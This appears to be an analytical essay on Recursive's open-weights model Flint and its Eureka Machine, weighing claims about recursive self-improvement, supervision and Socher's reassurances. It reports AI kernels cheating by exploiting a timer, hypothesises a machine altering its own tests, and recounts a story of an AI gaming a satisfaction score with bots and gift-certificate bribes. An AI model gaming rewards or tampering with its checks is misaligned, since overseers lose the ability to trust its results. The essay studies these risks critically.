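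Some critics had objected to the label "recursive self-improvement" before Flint existed. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) observed in September that startups now brand themselves as RSI companies, although the idea is much older. He dates the first concrete algorithms for it to his 1987 diploma thesis, written when computing cost about a hundred million times as much as it does today. He also warns against confusing learning how to learn with simple transfer, where a system trained on one set of images learns another set faster. The distinction could matter for Recursive's next model. If the Eureka Machine merely reuses Flint's best settings, that would be closer to transfer than to a better method of research.

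Recursive's business partners have also exaggerated its results. In an Amazon press release in July, the Amazon Web Services executive Jason Bennett said that Recursive's results had "outpaced years of community-driven optimization". He was referring to the June benchmarks, including the NanoGPT speedrun. By its own measurement, Recursive beat the speedrun record by 2.2 seconds, less than a thousandth of the time contestants have saved since May 2024. That fraction understates Recursive's achievement, because the last seconds are much harder to remove than the first, but "outpaced" is still a generous description.

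A weakness in the sceptic's argument is that much human AI research also consists of trying changes and keeping the ones that raise a score, and people don't usually call it less than research for that reason. The machine also seems to have gone beyond adjusting settings when it added a distillation stage to the compression recipe. If systems like this one learn to do every scorable job in model-building, models will become much cheaper to develop, so the sceptic, though right about the label, could still underestimate the technology.

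### The view that Flint is a warning

Someone worried about AI safety might also find Flint alarming because Recursive is so small. The company had fewer than 30 staff in May and released a competitive model in October. If a company that small can automate much of the work, many others could soon do the same, and governments that watch only a handful of large laboratories would miss them. No one in the coverage makes this argument. Constantin's remark about researchers' fears comes closest, but it doesn't mention the company's size.

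Recursive has a small staff, but few small companies have comparable resources. It has $650 million in funding, or more than $21 million for each of its 30 employees, and an agreement with Amazon worth another $410 million in computing over several years.

Flint isn't good evidence that automation has made models easier to build, because small teams such as Arcee AI's could also build them without the Eureka Machine. Other companies can download Flint and the program that runs it, but Recursive hasn't given them the Eureka Machine or any other means to copy its methods.

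The *Athanor* project is better evidence for the warning, because its agents post-trained a small model for about $12,000, which almost any company could afford. The project provides little evidence about building a model from scratch, but its team published the cost, which Recursive hasn't done for Flint.

A narrower version of the warning concerns supervision. Suppose 20 people run a system that carries out 5,000 experiments a day, and each person can properly check ten a day. They would see 4% of the work and rely on automatic checks for the rest. Large laboratories face the same problem, but a small company has fewer people whose main job is to look for trouble. Nothing suggests that anything went wrong during Flint's development, but an outsider couldn't tell either way. Outsiders also can't verify the more reassuring view that Socher put forward in December.

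### Socher's case for reassurance

At the Fortune conference on 7 December, the magazine's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, interviewed Socher on stage about the fear that self-improving AI could escape control. According to Lichtenberg, Socher said that the open release of Flint "hopefully will dispel some fears also, just because people can see".

Socher gave several other reasons for calm. Self-improvement comes in degrees, he said, and it needs computing power. Even a factory of robots that build robots would need supplies. People define the rewards and environments that Recursive's AI uses to improve. He also said companies will turn off an AI that doesn't do what they want, because they would lose money otherwise.

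Flint matters mainly to the first point, about what people can see. The argument is that people fear the process that produced Flint, can now examine Flint for themselves, and will learn from what they find whether the process is safe, but this last step doesn't follow from the other two.

### What people can learn from the weights

With open weights, anyone can measure Flint's speed, test its coding and look at how Recursive compressed each part. Researchers can also check one claim about the process, that Recursive built Flint from scratch. If Recursive had adapted another company's model, Flint's parameters would probably still resemble the original's.

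Even the product is hard to examine thoroughly. Flint consists of 40 billion numbers, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code, so testers have to give the model prompts and watch what it does. If it did something harmful on one prompt in a million, a tester who tried 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1% chance of seeing it.

The weights are far less informative about the Eureka Machine. Two versions of the Flint project could end with exactly the same file, even if the machine followed its instructions throughout one and repeatedly tried to alter its own tests in the other, with staff catching it each time. Someone who downloaded the file couldn't tell which history produced it. The example is realistic, since Recursive reportedly caught earlier kernels cheating by exploiting the timer, and a finished kernel carries no trace of the rejected ones.

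Socher could fairly reply that many people's fears are vaguer than this. Someone who imagines that any model built with AI's help must be strange or dangerous can correct that impression by running Flint on a laptop, where they will find a fairly ordinary coding assistant that sometimes needs its instructions broken into smaller steps. But researchers who worry about self-improving AI mostly worry about later systems that would be more capable and less supervised. They too would expect a small model in 2026 to be harmless, so Flint's good behaviour is little help in deciding between their view and Socher's.

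The open release also conflicts with Socher's point about turning AI off. Recursive could shut down a model that ran only on its own servers, but it can't recall Flint, because people have downloaded copies that work offline and the licence lets them alter the model freely. This loss of control probably matters little for Flint, since stronger open models were already available, but it would matter much more for a dangerous model.

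Evidence about the process would do more to calm informed critics. Recursive could publish:

- how often the Eureka Machine tried to cheat on its scores, and how staff found out
- which of its own tests and instructions the machine was able to change
- which outside systems it could reach, and who could stop it

It could also let independent researchers inspect the machine, much as Anthropic let METR assess its use of AI in research in October.

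### Do people stay in control by setting the rewards?

Defining an AI's rewards and environments isn't enough to determine what it does, so Socher's claim that people define them is not reassuring. A story he told on stage illustrates this. Someone asks an AI to raise a company's customer satisfaction score, and the quickest way is to build a million bots that call the service line and give top ratings. The person then requires the ratings to come from real customers, so the AI offers a $1,000 gift certificate for every call that ends in a perfect rating. At that rate, 5,000 perfect ratings would cost the company $5 million.

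In both cases, people defined the reward, and they noticed the problem because a million bots and a huge bill are hard to miss. Problems are harder to catch when the score rises and nothing looks wrong. Flint's faulty tool calls are a mild example, because the target benchmarks didn't reveal them. Nobody lost control of anything, but a good score on a target Recursive had accepted did not guarantee that the model worked as its users needed.

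Research on self-improving agents suggests a second difficulty. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), PhD student Alex Iacob says that such an agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". Once the agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure, its improvement slows or stops.

This partly supports Socher, since a test that people control also limits how far the system can go. But a company that wants superintelligence can't accept that limit for long and has to keep making the tests harder. The Cambridge team is working on a method that gets around the limit a fixed test sets. If AI helps to write the new tests, people define less of the reward. Recursive's evaluator was reportedly developed partly with AI assistance even before Flint. People might still set the overall goal and leave the rest to the system, but then safety would depend heavily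 on how well they had described that goal, and even a simple goal like the satisfaction score took at least two attempts to describe.

The argument from profit has a similar gap. Lichtenberg points out that it assumes the AI can be turned off. The argument also works best when the paying customer notices the fault. Programmers who use Flint have good reason to complain about bad tool calls, and Recursive has good reason to listen. The Eureka Machine doesn't have users outside the company who could complain in the same way, so a fault there might not cost Recursive anything until it affected a product.

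Socher said an AI that people ask to hack will get better at hacking, and called this "a major issue". He opposed a general pause in AI development, arguing that it would benefit the companies already in front. He may be right, but he isn't neutral, because a pause would also stop Recursive from catching up with those companies.

### Facts, definitions and forecasts

People who disagree about Flint could be disagreeing about different things. More information from Recursive would resolve some of these disputes but not affect others.

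| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the main ideas come from the machine or from staff? | Fact about Flint | Recursive's experiment records |
| How much longer would the team have taken without the machine? | Fact about Flint | A controlled comparison on similar work |
| Did building Flint make the machine a better researcher? | Fact about Flint | Tests of the machine from before and after |
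| Does helping to build a separate model count as self-improvement? | Meaning | An agreed definition |
| Can a process be recursive if people approve each step? | Meaning | An agreed definition |
| Will AI research soon speed up dramatically? | Forecast | Mainly evidence from the largest laboratories |
| Will people keep control of much stronger systems? | Forecast | Research on those systems as they appear |

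Disputes about what "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) means are easy to mistake for disputes about evidence. In May, Socher said that nobody had achieved it. In late November, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, listed "Recursive self-improvement is already happening" among the topics of a podcast he had appeared on. Schmidhuber thinks that self-improving software has become practical but that full RSI will also require hardware that improves itself in the physical world. Even a Eureka Machine that rewrote all of its own code would not meet his standard for full RSI. None of the three was discussing Flint, and they could agree on every fact about how Recursive built it and still disagree about whether it belonged to an age of self-improving AI.

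The forecasts concern a separate question, how soon AI might greatly speed up progress. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed to a warning in the document Anthropic filed before selling its shares. The company wrote that it might imminently meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Two weeks later, posting as Zvi in *AI #195* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also might not.

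Flint has almost no bearing on either statement. Anthropic's warning is about its own research, which uses far stronger models than Flint and draws on measurements from inside the company. Anthropic's progress could slow down next year because of a chip shortage even if the Eureka Machine did everything Recursive credits it with, and Anthropic could be right even if Recursive's engineers had all the important ideas for Flint.
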